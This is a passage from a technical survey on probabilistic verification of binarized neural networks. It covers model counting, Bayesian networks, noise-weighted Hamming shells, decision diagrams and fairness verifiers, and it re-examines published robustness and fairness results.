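The prediction changes for at most 27.5 percent of the pairs in this query, so every change could come from an impossible pair. With only husbands and wives excluded, the rate for ARCH3 among the remaining pairs could be anywhere from 0 to 41 percent. The gender query has a similar problem because it compares male and female husbands in a census that recorded only marriages between a man and a woman.

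The gender results also differ in direction between networks, even though all four were trained on the same dataset: ARCH1 and ARCH2 more often predict a high income for the male copy, while ARCH3 and ARCH4 more often do so for the female copy. This may be because "husband" already implies "male" in real records, so training does little to determine how a network responds when the two conflict. Repeating the count only on records without such conflicts would test this.

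The obvious constraint is that a husband must be male and married. Applying it to both copies of the input removes husbands from the marital-status and gender queries, because changing either attribute breaks the constraint. The query can keep husbands only if it lets the family role change along with marital status. This requires a distribution that specifies which roles divorced people have and how often.

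A user could also derive constraints by forbidding every combination absent from the data. But a combination that one person in 50,000 has would have a 38 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 48,842 records, the size of the Adult dataset. This rule would therefore exclude some real people.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent combinations that are unusual as well as those that are impossible. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which an arrow from one variable to another makes the first a *parent* of the second. Each variable has a table of probabilities with one row for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of an input is a product with one factor from each table:

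$$D(x) = \prod_i \Pr[x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i].$$

Without arrows, this is a product distribution.

Chavira and Darwiche (2008), in *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting*, reduced calculations with such networks to weighted counting on a set of clauses. Encodings of this type add variables whose weights are the numbers from the tables.

A simple version adds one variable for each table row. The variable acts as a biased coin that is true with the probability in that row. Clauses make $x_i$ equal the coin when the parents have the row's values. The input bits have no weights. Each input fixes one coin in each table, and the weights of these coins multiply to $D(x)$. All other coins are free, and the two weights of a free coin add to 1. The weighted count of the violating solutions is therefore $D(V)$.

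Each added parent doubles the number of rows in a bit's table. If each of the 66 census bits has three parents, the tables have 528 rows and need 528 coins. A bit with 16 parents has 65,536 rows, more than the number of records in Adult, so some rows have no data. *An Improved CNF Encoding Scheme for Probabilistic Inference*, by Bart, Koriche and colleagues, shrinks an encoding by Chavira and Darwiche. It stores categories as binary codes, as NPAQ does for race, and leaves the most frequent number in each table implicit. The paper shows that the new formula always has fewer variables and clauses.

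An unweighted counter such as ApproxMC would need several more variables for each coin. Chain formulas offer a cheaper route, because any input selects only one row per table and the rows can share their new variables. Suppose all probabilities in the table for bit $i$ have the denominator $q_i$. For a row $u$ with probability $p/q_i$, the conditions are

$$(\text{parents} = u) \wedge x_i \Rightarrow \varphi_{p,m}, \qquad (\text{parents} = u) \wedge \neg x_i \Rightarrow \varphi_{q_i - p,\,m}.$$

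A probability of 0 becomes a clause that forbids the combination. Each input then has $D(x) \cdot q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$ solutions. The divisor is still a known constant, so the (ε, δ) guarantee carries over to $D(V)$.

With this encoding, arrows add clauses but need no more new variables than independent weights of the same precision. Precision still requires many new variables. Probabilities in sixteenths take up to four per bit, or up to 264 for a census record. DeWeight failed on 58 percent of its formulas, which averaged only 2.44 new variables per bit.

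For example, suppose $x_1$ is 1 with probability 1/2, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ each agree with it with probability 3/4, independently of each other. The property fails only if $x_2$ and $x_3$ both disagree with $x_1$, which has probability 1/16, or 6.25 percent. Independent weights give 25 percent, because all bit frequencies are again 1/2.

A network with arrows from $x_1$ to the other two bits gives this answer. It needs two new variables for $x_2$. At least one must be 1 if $x_2 = x_1$, and both must be 1 otherwise. Two more variables follow the same rule for $x_3$. The inputs 011 and 100 then have one solution each and the divisor is $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 4 = 32$, so the result is 2/32.

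The arrows must be in the right places. Suppose the user instead fits a network with arrows from $x_1$ to $x_2$ and from $x_2$ to $x_3$. In the data, $x_3$ agrees with $x_2$ with probability 5/8. The property fails when $x_2$ differs from $x_1$ and $x_3$ agrees with $x_2$, so this network gives a failure probability of $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac58$, or 15.6 percent. The numbers in its tables are all correct, and the error comes entirely from the missing arrow between $x_1$ and $x_3$.

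### Independent and correlated features in fairness verification

Fairness verifiers have measured this error in some cases, mostly for classifiers much simpler than neural networks. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) computed how likely each group is to get a favourable prediction from decision trees, logical rules and linear classifiers. It used stochastic satisfiability, a relative of weighted counting in which some variables are random and the solver chooses the others to maximise the probability.

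Their main example is a decision tree for health insurance that never looks at age. It accepts people who pass a fitness test $F$ and a low income threshold $I$, and people who fail $F$ but pass a high income threshold $J$. If the tests are independent, the acceptance rate is

$$\Pr[F]\Pr[I] + (1 - \Pr[F])\Pr[J].$$

| Frequencies taken from | $F$ | $I$ | $J$ | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
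| Everyone | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| People aged 40 and over | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| People under 40 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

With the frequencies for everyone, both age groups have the same acceptance rate and the classifier looks fair. With separate frequencies, younger people are almost four times as likely to get insurance. (The paper gives the rate for older people as 0.18, but the printed frequencies yield 0.188.)

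Using separate frequencies amounts to a Bayesian network with an arrow from age to each test. It needs no extra variables, but it requires one count per group. In the Adult data, Ghosh and colleagues used up to 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. *Disparate impact*, the lowest acceptance rate divided by the highest, fell from around 0.9 with five groups to 0.3 with 40. Noise may explain part of this drop, because smaller groups have less reliable frequencies and the highest and lowest of 40 noisy rates lie further apart than those of five.

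For the insurance tree, the exact disparate impact is 0.26. Justicia returned 0.25, while two earlier verifiers, FairSquare and VeriFair, returned 0.99. They probably failed because of the distribution they received, since 0.99 is almost exactly what frequencies for the whole population imply, and both tools can handle Bayesian networks. The FairSquare benchmark's 39 problems use one population model with independent features and two Bayesian networks. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama presented VeriFair in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018).

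AIF360, a toolkit that evaluates the classifier on a sample, also returned 0.25. Ghosh and colleagues prefer Justicia because the standard deviation of its results was 10 to 100 times lower across different sample sizes. But a model with one frequency per bit has few numbers to estimate, so its results will be stable even when the independence assumption makes them wrong. Their theoretical error bound doesn't cover this mistake either, because it assumes independence and bounds only the error from estimating frequencies on a finite sample.

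The same researchers, Ghosh, Basu and Meel, later built FVGM (Fairness Verification with Graphical Models), which learns a Bayesian network from the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models* gives the example of a classifier that accepts when $P + Q + R - S \ge 2$, which is also the form of a binarized neuron. $P$ is the sensitive attribute, and the other three bits are 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. If they are independent of $P$, the acceptance rates are 0.55 for $P = 1$ and 0.14 for $P = 0$. Adding an arrow from $P$ to $Q$, so that $Q$ is 1 with probability 0.6 when $P = 1$ and 0.3 when $P = 0$, changes these rates to 0.65 and 0.11 and lowers disparate impact from 0.25 to 0.16.

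The accuracy tests used synthetic datasets for which the exact answer could be calculated. For support vector machines (a type of linear classifier) with five features, the exact disparate impact averaged 0.089 over 100 datasets. FVGM returned 0.094, while Justicia, FairSquare and VeriFair all returned at least 0.233.

Ghosh and colleagues blame the gap on ignored correlations, but in these datasets the other features are independent once the sensitive attribute is fixed. Separate frequencies for each group, together with a constraint that puts each value in exactly one bin, would capture nearly all of the structure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that groups should not be ignored, but only weak evidence that more elaborate networks are needed.

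FVGM works only for linear classifiers, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables in the Bayesian network. FVGM solved all 100 test problems from five real datasets, whereas Justicia timed out on about 20. The exact answers for real datasets are unknown, so these runs compare only speed.

FVGM can also measure the effect of a single feature's distribution by replacing it with a uniform one and computing the change in the rate of positive predictions. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, making the age distribution uniform changed this rate more for men than for women.

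### Generator networks

A second binarized network can take the place of the probability tables. This *generator* $g$ turns $r$ random bits $z$ into an input $g(z)$ for the classifier. If all $2^r$ random strings are equally likely, the probability of an input is the share of strings that produce it:

$$D_g(x) = \frac{|\{z : g(z) = x\}|}{2^r}.$$

Summing over the violation set gives

$$D_g(V) = \frac{|\{z : g(z) \in V\}|}{2^r}.$$

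The probability of a violation under the generated distribution is therefore an unweighted count divided by a constant, and the (ε, δ) guarantee still holds. To compute the count, the user joins the formulas for the generator, the classifier and the property, and counts over $z$. The sampling set must contain the random bits, not the input bits, because counting over the input bits would give the number of different violating inputs the generator can produce, without their probabilities.

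One random bit is enough for each of the two extreme majority datasets. The generator $g(z) = (z, z, z)$ produces 000 and 111, which never violate the property, and $g(z) = (z, \neg z, \neg z)$ produces 011 and 100, which always do. The dataset in which each of the other two bits agrees with $x_1$ three times out of four requires five random bits. One sets $x_1$, and each of the other two input bits differs from $x_1$ only if its own two random bits are both 1. Two of the 32 random strings produce a violation, so the probability of a violation is again 1/16.

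A generator can keep the sampling set small. With 50 random bits, an XOR constraint contains 25 variables on average, compared with about 172 for a 100-pixel image with one-decimal weights. But the counter then has to handle a second network. A generator with 50 random bits, 100 hidden neurons and 100 output pixels has 15,000 weights, more than the 11,000 in ARCH1.

It also places two more layers in front of the classifier, which may slow the counter considerably. ARCH4, the deepest of the NPAQ architectures, accounted for 27 of the 31 timeouts, but it was also the widest, so depth may not be the only cause.

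A generator with $r$ random bits can produce at most $2^r$ different inputs, and all others have probability 0. If it never produces a certain style of handwriting, the count misses every failure on that style. It may also produce images that look nothing like digits, and failures on those will raise the count. The guarantee covers neither error, because it only concerns how well the counter estimates $D_g(V)$.

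Running the classifier directly is sometimes better than counting when the user has a generator. With 20 random bits, there are about a million strings, so the user can run the classifier on all of them and get an exact answer. With more bits, the user can test a random sample of strings, which is likely to be faster than counting unless violations are rare.

In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) propose a related approach in which the input distribution is part of the specification and can be a learned model. Their method integrates over regions of continuous inputs, whereas a Boolean counter counts bit patterns. Their models assign probabilities to inputs directly instead of generating the inputs from random bits. One type is the sum-product network, which combines simple distributions through weighted sums and products.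 Another is the density estimation tree, which splits the input space with a series of tests and gives each resulting region a probability.

Density trees would also suit an ordinary Boolean counter. If region $R_j$ has probability $\pi_j$ and all inputs within it are equally likely, then

$$D(V) = \sum_j \pi_j \, \frac{|V \cap R_j|}{|R_j|}.$$

This requires one unweighted count per region and no new variables. But a balanced tree with about 1,000 regions tests only ten pixels of each image, so the other 90 remain uniform noise.

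## Weights from a model of input noise

A Bayesian network or a generator has to describe every input a classifier might receive. It is easier to ask how often the classifier changes its answer when noise flips a few pixels of a given image, because the distribution then only has to describe the noise. If every pixel is equally likely to flip, unweighted counts are enough, as long as each number of flips is counted separately.

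### NPAQ's counts around test images

Baluta and colleagues picked 30 MNIST test images at random and counted the *adversarial inputs* around each one, which are nearby images that the network labels differently. They counted those with at most two flipped pixels together, and those with exactly three, four and five separately. The table shows the average number of adversarial inputs per test image, with their share of all images at that distance in brackets. We calculated the last column from the others.

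| Network | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips | Up to 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 76% | 561 (11.1%) | 26,631 (16.5%) | 685,415 (17.5%) | 16,765,457 (22.3%) | 22.0% |
| ARCH2 | 79% | 789 (15.6%) | 35,156 (21.7%) | 928,964 (23.7%) | 21,011,934 (27.9%) | 27.7% |
| ARCH3 | 80% | 518 (10.3%) | 24,015 (14.9%) | 638,530 (16.3%) | 18,096,758 (24.0%) | 23.6% |
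| ARCH4 | 88% | 664 (13.1%) | 25,917 (16.0%) | 830,129 (21.2%) | 29,138,314 (38.7%) | 37.8% |

The last column is almost the same as the one before it. The ball of images within five flips contains 79,375,496 images, and 75,287,520 of them, or 95 percent, are exactly five flips away. Images within two flips make up only 0.006 percent of the ball. A uniform count over the ball therefore gives very little information about small disturbances.

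Baluta and colleagues conclude that ARCH1 has the fewest adversarial inputs up to five flips and ARCH4 the most. This is true of the whole ball, but at every distance below five flips, ARCH3 has fewer than ARCH1 and ARCH2 has more than ARCH4. The five-flip figure for ARCH4 is the least reliable in the table, because 17 of its 30 counts timed out.

Such counts may be inaccurate. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, computed exact counts with decision diagrams and compared them with NPAQ's estimates for four networks of their own. Only 89 of 115 estimates, or 77 percent, were within the allowed factor of 1.8. The guaranteed rate is 80 percent, so chance could explain the shortfall. But in other tests ApproxMC was far more accurate than its guarantee requires, so 26 misses suggest that the two tools did not count quite the same thing or that one of them has a fault.

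The exact results also contain an inconsistency. For one network, Zhang and colleagues report that 97 percent of the images within four flips are adversarial, averaged over the nine test images for which NPAQ finished. In another of their tables, that share is at most 3 percent for four of the ten test images. At least three of those four must be among the nine, so the average can't be higher than about 68 percent.

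### Weighting each shell by its probability

Baluta and colleagues don't weight their counts by distance. The derivation and the results that follow are our own, based on their published numbers.

Suppose noise flips each of $n$ pixels independently with probability $p$. An image that differs from the original in exactly $k$ pixels then has probability $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. This depends only on $k$, so all images in a Hamming shell are equally likely. Let $S_k$ be the shell at distance $k$ and let

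$$v_k = \frac{|V \cap S_k|}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

be its violation fraction. Adding up the probabilities of all the violating images gives

$$D(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} |V \cap S_k|\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}\, v_k.$$

The factor in front of $v_k$ is the binomial probability of exactly $k$ flips. The probability of a violation is therefore a weighted average of the shells' violation fractions, and an unweighted counter can estimate each fraction. Because the fractions don't depend on $p$, the same counts work for any noise level.

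For the majority neuron, take 000 as the original input. The two violating inputs, 100 and 011, are then one and two flips away. Each of these shells contains three inputs, so $v_1 = v_2 = 1/3$, while $v_0 = v_3 = 0$. The formula gives

$$3p(1-p)^2 \cdot \tfrac13 + 3p^2(1-p) \cdot \tfrac13 = p(1-p).$$

This is 9 percent at $p = 0.1$. At $p = 1/2$ all eight inputs are equally likely, and the result is 25 percent, as before.

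The formula also shows that counting uniformly over a ball is equivalent to assuming noise that flips every pixel with probability 1/2, restricted to the rare cases in which at most five of the 100 pixels change.

### ARCH1 with 1 percent noise

With $p = 0.01$, noise flips one pixel per image on average. We assume for now that the network labels the unperturbed image correctly.

| Flips | Probability | Violation fraction for ARCH1 | Contribution |
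|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| 1 | 37.0% | not published | ? |
| 2 | 18.5% | not published | ? |
| 3 | 6.1% | 16.5% | 1.00% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 17.5% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 22.3% | 0.06% |
| 6 or more | 0.05% | not published | at most 0.05% |

Shells 3 to 5 together contribute about 1.3 percentage points. The five-flip shell, which determines almost all of the result under the uniform distribution, contributes less than a tenth of a point here.

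Most of the uncertainty comes from the 561 adversarial inputs within two flips. Each image one flip away has a probability of about 0.37 percent, 99 times that of each image two flips away. If all 561 are two flips away, they contribute 2.1 percentage points and the total is about 3.4 percent. If they include all 100 images one flip away, they contribute 38.7 points and the total is about 40 percent. Baluta and colleagues' counts are compatible with either total or anything in between.

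The averages for larger distances suggest that violations don't become less common with distance. If so, the range is narrower, because at most 11 percent of the one-flip images can be adversarial, which limits the total to about 7.5 percent. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the share of adversarial inputs need not grow with the radius.

Their results include a network with the same layer sizes as ARCH1 and an accuracy of 75 percent. It classified six of the ten test images correctly. No single flip produced a wrong label for four of these six, but at least four of the 100 possible flips did for each of the other two. If ARCH1 behaved the same way, at most a third of its one-flip images could be adversarial, and the total would be at most about 16 percent. Six images are too few to rely on, but they make the upper end of the range unlikely.

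Counting the adversarial images with one flip separately would settle nearly all of this. Each such image adds 0.37 percentage points to the total. Running the network on 100 images per test image, or 3,000 in all, would find them without a model counter. Baluta, Shen and colleagues have published their code for *NPAQ*, and Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2020) released formulas for individual images with two and three flips as benchmarks for counting programs. Anyone could add a constraint to a two-flip formula to allow only one flip.

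The range also depends on the assumption that the unperturbed image (the zero-flip shell) is not a violation. This is true by definition if "adversarial" means that the label differs from the network's own label for the original. If it means that the label differs from the true digit, every test image the network misclassifies is itself a violation, with a weight of 36.6 percent. ARCH1 misclassifies 24 percent of test images, so both ends of the range would rise by about nine points, to 12 and 49 percent.

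The published counts are also estimates. If the averages for shells 3 to 5 are correct to within a factor of 1.8, the contribution of 1.3 points could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.4.

### Adversarial training under noise

The weights can change whether a defence appears to work. Baluta and colleagues tested two versions of adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to the training data. One version generated these inputs in advance and retrained the network on them and the original data. The other generated new ones during training and replaced half of each batch with them. With four architectures and two training stages, this gave 16 hardened networks.

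In 11 of the 16 cases, the hardened network had more adversarial inputs within two flips than the original. For ARCH1, for example, the first defence increased the average from 561 to 942 after one epoch. Baluta and colleagues read these results as confirming earlier claims that plain binarized networks are more robust than hardened ones. However, the guarantee allows estimates of two equal counts to differ by a factor of up to 3.24, and all 16 ratios are well within that range.

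Even exact counts don't show which network is more reliable under noise if they combine violations at one and two flips. At $p = 0.01$, 381 additional violations at two flips would raise the probability of a violation by 1.4 percentage points, but the hardened network would still be more reliable if it had just four fewer violations at one flip. The training might well have this effect, since an attack that needs only one flip is the easiest to find.

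### Tilt and computing cost

Splitting the ball into shells removes the large tilt that made WeightMC impractical for network inputs. With $p = 0.01$, each additional flip makes an image 99 times less likely. The tilt over all $2^{100}$ images can therefore be as large as $99^{100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{199}$. In a ball of radius five, the tilt is at most $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion. Within one shell it is 1, so an ordinary unweighted counter is enough. PartitionedWeightMC uses the same idea when it groups inputs of similar weight.

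The alternative is to treat the noise as literal weights. A pixel that is dark in the original is lit with probability 0.01, and one that is lit stays lit with probability 0.99. DeWeight would need seven new variables per pixel for these weights, or 700 for the whole image, while counting by shell needs none.

As with weight bands, the (ε, δ) guarantee also holds for the sum if the allowed failure probability is divided among the shells. With three estimated shells and an overall $\delta$ of 0.2, each shell gets about 0.067. Shells that the counter leaves out would add at most the probability of the corresponding numbers of flips to the sum. This probability is negligible for ARCH1 at 1 percent noise, but at 5 percent noise the probability of more than five flips is 38 percent.

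Shells can also be counted exactly. When Zhang and colleagues' tool searches for the largest safe distance around an image, it can extend the ball one shell at a time and analyse only the new shell. For the network shaped like ARCH1, building the diagrams took about 11 minutes per image for a ball of up to four flips and almost five hours for up to five. Running the network on all 79 million images within five flips would be faster if a program could process more than about 4,600 images per second.

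Simulation is easier still when the probability is a few percent. With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, the standard error for a probability of 3.4 percent is 0.18 percentage points.

Larger images need counts at greater distances, because the same noise rate flips more pixels. For a network with 784 input pixels, Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the ten test images had no adversarial inputs within six flips. However, 1 percent noise flips about eight of the 784 pixels on average, and the chance that it flips more than six, which is outside the region they checked, is about two in three.

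### Averaging over test images

The calculation for ARCH1 used averages over 30 images, not the counts for one image. This is valid because the formula is linear. If $v_{k,i}$ is the violation fraction at distance $k$ from test image $i$, and there are $N$ test images, then

$$\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_k \binom{n}{k} p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\, v_{k,i} = \sum_k \binom{n}{k} p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\, \bar v_k,$$

where $\bar v_k$ is the average fraction in shell $k$. The result is the probability of a violation when someone picks a test image at random and noise then disturbs it. Unlike a single product distribution, this mixture keeps the shapes of real digits, because most noisy copies still resemble the image they came from.

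But this approach is limited by the sample of images. The average share of adversarial inputs within two flips was 11.1 percent for ARCH1, but with only 30 images, the standard error could be almost six percentage points if a few images account for most of the adversarial inputs. Timeouts are also a problem when the images that time out differ from the rest. ARCH1 had no timeouts, but ARCH4's average at five flips covers only the 13 images whose counts finished.

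An average over several input regions can also favour a different network than a single region does. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compared two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 voice measurements. For one patient, they let two measurements take 33 values each, which gives a region of 1,089 inputs. Network A misclassified 12 of these inputs and network B 273. Averaged over 11 such regions, however, B was right on 95.4 percent of inputs and A on 90.4 percent. In their respective worst regions, B was right on 74.9 percent and A on 42.7 percent.

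Downing and colleagues suggest choosing between the networks by how important an individual input is. Their figures also depend on giving all 1,089 combinations the same weight. A reading at the far end of the range counts as much as one close to the patient's actual value, although ordinary measurement error would make the closer reading much more likely. With so few inputs, a user could run the network on each one and apply any weights.

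### Pixels with different flip rates

The shell formula works for any noise in which all sets of $k$ pixels are equally likely to flip. The number of flips doesn't have to follow a binomial distribution. But the formula fails if some pixels flip more often than others.

Take the majority neuron with the original input 000 again, and suppose the flip rates of the three bits are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The violating inputs 100 and 011 then have probabilities

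$$0.3 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.9 = 0.243 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \cdot 0.1 \cdot 0.1 = 0.007,$$

so the probability of a violation is 25 percent. If the second bit has the high rate instead of the first, the probabilities are 0.063 and 0.027, and the total is 9 percent. The violation fractions of the shells and the probability of each number of flips are the same in both cases. The shell formula gives 14.3 percent for both and is wrong each time.

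Pixels in the digit images are likely to flip at unequal rates. A small change in the brightness of the original greyscale image would mostly flip pixels close to the threshold between black and white, which tend to lie along the edges of a stroke. Smudges are a different problem because they flip neighbouring pixels together.

If there are only a few different rates, a user can group the pixels by rate and run a separate count for each combination of flip numbers across the groups. All images within a combination are equally likely. With at most five flips in total, two groups require 21 counts and three require 56. If every pixel has its own rate, each image needs its own weight, and the user again needs literal weights and a method such as DeWeight.

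### Perturbations chosen by the user

The region can also be more specific than a ball around an image. *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models* (Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues, 2022) presents CLIME, which lets users define the permitted perturbations with a Boolean formula. CLIME samples inputs that satisfy the formula, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The largest coefficients are the explanation for the original prediction. The linear model's *fidelity* is the share of inputs in the region on which it agrees with the classifier.

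One example from Shrotri and colleagues uses records of a bank's clients. The constraints require, for instance, that a client who has never been contacted has no recorded outcome from a previous contact, and that students are unmarried and under 35. Average fidelity was 0.90 without constraints and 0.89 with them. When they also limited the region to clients who had never been contacted, average fidelity rose to 0.98. The classifiers were the same throughout, so fidelity depends on the region as well as the classifier, as a violation fraction does.

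CLIME follows the earlier program LIME, which perturbs each feature independently. Shrotri and colleagues observe that LIME's samples almost always lie far from the original input, and they attribute this to the independence. But the distance comes from the high rate at which LIME changes features, since samples made by flipping each feature independently at a rate of 1 percent stay close to the original.

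Samples far from the original can hide a classifier's bias. Shrotri and colleagues tested a published attack in which the classifier uses race to classify records that look realistic and a harmless feature to classify those that look artificial. On reoffending data, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in all 200 explanations. CLIME sampled only records within a chosen number of changes from each of the original's three nearest neighbours. Race ranked first in 60 percent of its explanations when the limit was two changes, but the harmless feature ranked first almost every time when the limit was five or more.

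CLIME samples as uniformly as possible within the region, so a wider limit probably makes most of the sampled records distant, just as inputs with five flips make up most of NPAQ's ball. Shrotri and colleagues describe weighted sampling as a straightforward extension. If each change to a record lowered its weight, a wide region would still produce mostly close records, and race might remain visible at larger limits.

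## Exact and continuous methods that take the distribution as an input

A user who changes the weights usually has to count again. DeWeight, for example, needs a new formula and a new run of ApproxMC for each set of literal weights. Compilation avoids this by turning the violation set into a diagram once. A single pass over the diagram then gives the exact probability under any literal weights, but the diagram can be too large to build. Similarly, methods for networks with real-valued inputs split the input space into regions and add up the probabilities of those that violate the property.

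### One diagram, many distributions

A *binary decision diagram* is a flow chart for a Boolean function. Each node tests one variable and has an exit for 0 and an exit for 1, and every path ends at "yes" or "no". All paths test the variables in the same order, and the diagram stores identical parts only once.

For the majority neuron, the diagram for the violation set (011 and 100) has five nodes. The top node tests $x_1$. If $x_1$ is 0, two nodes check that $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. If $x_1$ is 1, two other nodes check that they are both 0.

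Let $p_i$ be the probability that bit $i$ is 1. The "yes" end has the value 1 and the "no" end has the value 0. A node that tests $x_i$ has the value

$$v = p_i\, v_1 + (1-p_i)\, v_0,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the values at its two exits. The value of the top node is the probability of a violation. If a path skips a variable, the calculation needs no correction, because the variable's two weights add up to 1.

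With a probability of 9/10 for each bit, the pass from bottom to top looks like this:

| Node | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$, must be 1 | 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 | 0.9 |
| $x_3$, must be 0 | 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1 | 0.1 |
| $x_2$, must be 1 | 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0 | 0.81 |
| $x_2$, must be 0 | 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $x_1$ | 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.81 | 0.09 |

The probability of a violation is 9 percent, compared with 25 percent under the uniform distribution. Repeating the pass with weights of 1/3 gives 2/9, as DeWeight's rewriting did. The work per node is the same for all weights, so neither a large tilt nor many decimals makes the pass slower.

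The user can also handle a mixture of product distributions by running one pass per component and averaging the results, weighted by how often each component occurs. The dataset split evenly between 000 and 111 is a mixture of two product distributions, one with all weights 0 and one with all weights 1. Both passes return 0, the correct answer. For the dataset split between 011 and 100, both passes return 1. A single set of bit frequencies gave 25 percent for both datasets.

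Using 1 percent noise around each of 60,000 training images would take 60,000 passes through the compiled diagram but no new compilation. Bayesian-network encodings are less convenient because their extra variables must first be added to the diagram.

### Binarized networks as decision diagrams

A single binarized neuron is easy to compile. Zhang and colleagues represent the condition "at least $k$ of $n$ literals are true" as a grid, in which a true literal leads one step down and a false one leads one step right. The grid has about $k(n-k)$ nodes, or roughly 2,500 for a threshold of 50 on 100 literals. The direct translation would need about $10^{29}$ clauses for the same threshold.

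Combining the neurons is difficult. BDD4BNN, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, joins the diagrams layer by layer into one diagram per output class. At each layer, it considers only the values that the previous layer can produce for inputs in the chosen region. Zhang and colleagues tried to compile five classifiers of digits over their whole input space, with a limit of eight hours.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Time | Nodes |
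|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | about 0 seconds | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 96 | 25.1% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 25 | 27.1% | 3 hours | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | timeout | – |

Guessing among ten digits is right 10 percent of the time, so the four networks that compiled have little practical use. They are also small enough to test exhaustively. A program that ran the 36-input network on 6.3 million inputs per second would test all $2^{36}$ possible inputs in the same three hours.

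Compilation scales much better inside a Hamming ball. For a network with 784 inputs, 180 hidden neurons and 88 percent accuracy, BDD4BNN took four minutes on average to compile the ball of up to six flips around a test image. The ball holds about $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ images, so testing them all in the same time would require processing more than a trillion images per second. The largest network, with 200 hidden neurons, took about three hours per image, and compilation timed out on one of the ten images.

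Wide layers seem to be a bigger obstacle than a large number of inputs. For a network with only 100 inputs but a hidden layer of 100 neurons, BDD4BNN ran out of memory on all ten images at six flips.

Zhang and colleagues define the probability of an adversarial input as the adversarial share of the ball, which assumes a uniform distribution. A pass over their diagrams with a separate flip rate for each pixel would give an exact answer when the rates differ, a case that counting by shell gets wrong. For the network with 180 hidden neurons, the program held about 2.9 million nodes at six flips, so such a pass should take seconds at most. A pass over the diagram of the ball, which has only a few thousand nodes, gives the denominator for a conditional probability.

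*Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, adds parallel computation and a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST. Its largest network is the same size as before.

### Robustness averaged over all images

A network with 256 input pixels can be compiled over its whole input space if its neurons have few connections. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to distinguish two handwritten digits in 16 × 16 images. The networks had binary inputs and activations but real-valued weights. They compiled the networks into *sentential decision diagrams*, which allow counting in one pass and can be much smaller than binary decision diagrams.

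Each network applies a 3 × 3 filter at 49 positions and a 2 × 2 filter at nine positions, and a final neuron combines the nine results. No neuron has more than nine inputs, and because of the filters' spacing, at most 169 of the 256 pixels can affect the output. This sparse structure probably explains why the diagrams had between 203 and 5,900 nodes, while the fully connected network with 64 inputs timed out.

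Shi and colleagues measured an image's robustness as the smallest number of pixel flips that changes its label. For two networks that distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2, they averaged this number over all $2^{256}$ possible images with equal weight, and separately over the test images.

| Network | Test accuracy | Average flips needed, all images | Average flips needed, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
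| Net 1 | 98.18% | 11.77 | 4.47 |
| Net 2 | 96.93% | 3.62 | 2.61 |

The uniform average makes both networks look more robust than they are on real digits. It ranks them correctly but exaggerates the difference between them. Net 1 needs 3.3 times as many flips as Net 2 over all images, but only 1.7 times as many on the test images.

Shi and colleagues used only uniform counts on the diagrams, but their algorithm would also work with weights. For each number $k$, it builds a diagram of the inputs that need exactly $k$ flips and counts them. Weighting these counts gives the average number of flips under any product distribution. In the majority neuron, 000 and 111 need two flips and the other inputs need one, so the uniform average is 1.25. If each bit is 1 with probability 9/10, the average rises to 1.73, because 111 has a probability of 72.9 percent.

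### Weighted model integration

A real-valued input usually has probability 0 at any exact value, so the weights have to be densities. Weighted model integration extends weighted counting to formulas that contain linear inequalities as well as Boolean variables. For a formula $\Delta$ and a weight function $w$, it computes

$$\text{WMI}(\Delta, w) = \sum_{\mu} \int_{\mu} w_\mu(x)\, dx,$$

where $\mu$ runs over the consistent ways to make each inequality and Boolean variable true or false so that $\Delta$ holds. Each $\mu$ describes a region with flat sides, and $w_\mu$ is the density there.

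Morettin and colleagues illustrate this with two numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1 and a Boolean variable $A$ that can be true only if $x + y \le 1$. The weight is $x$ if $x + y \le 1$ and 1 otherwise, and it is multiplied by $y$ if $A$ is false. There are three regions:

- $A$ true and $x+y \le 1$, with an integral of 1/6
- $A$ false and $x+y \le 1$, with an integral of 1/24
- $A$ false and $x+y > 1$, with an integral of 1/3

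The total is 13/24, so $A$ is true with probability $\tfrac{1/6}{13/24} = \tfrac{4}{13}$, or about 31 percent. With a constant weight, the probability would be 1/3 because the three regions have the same area.

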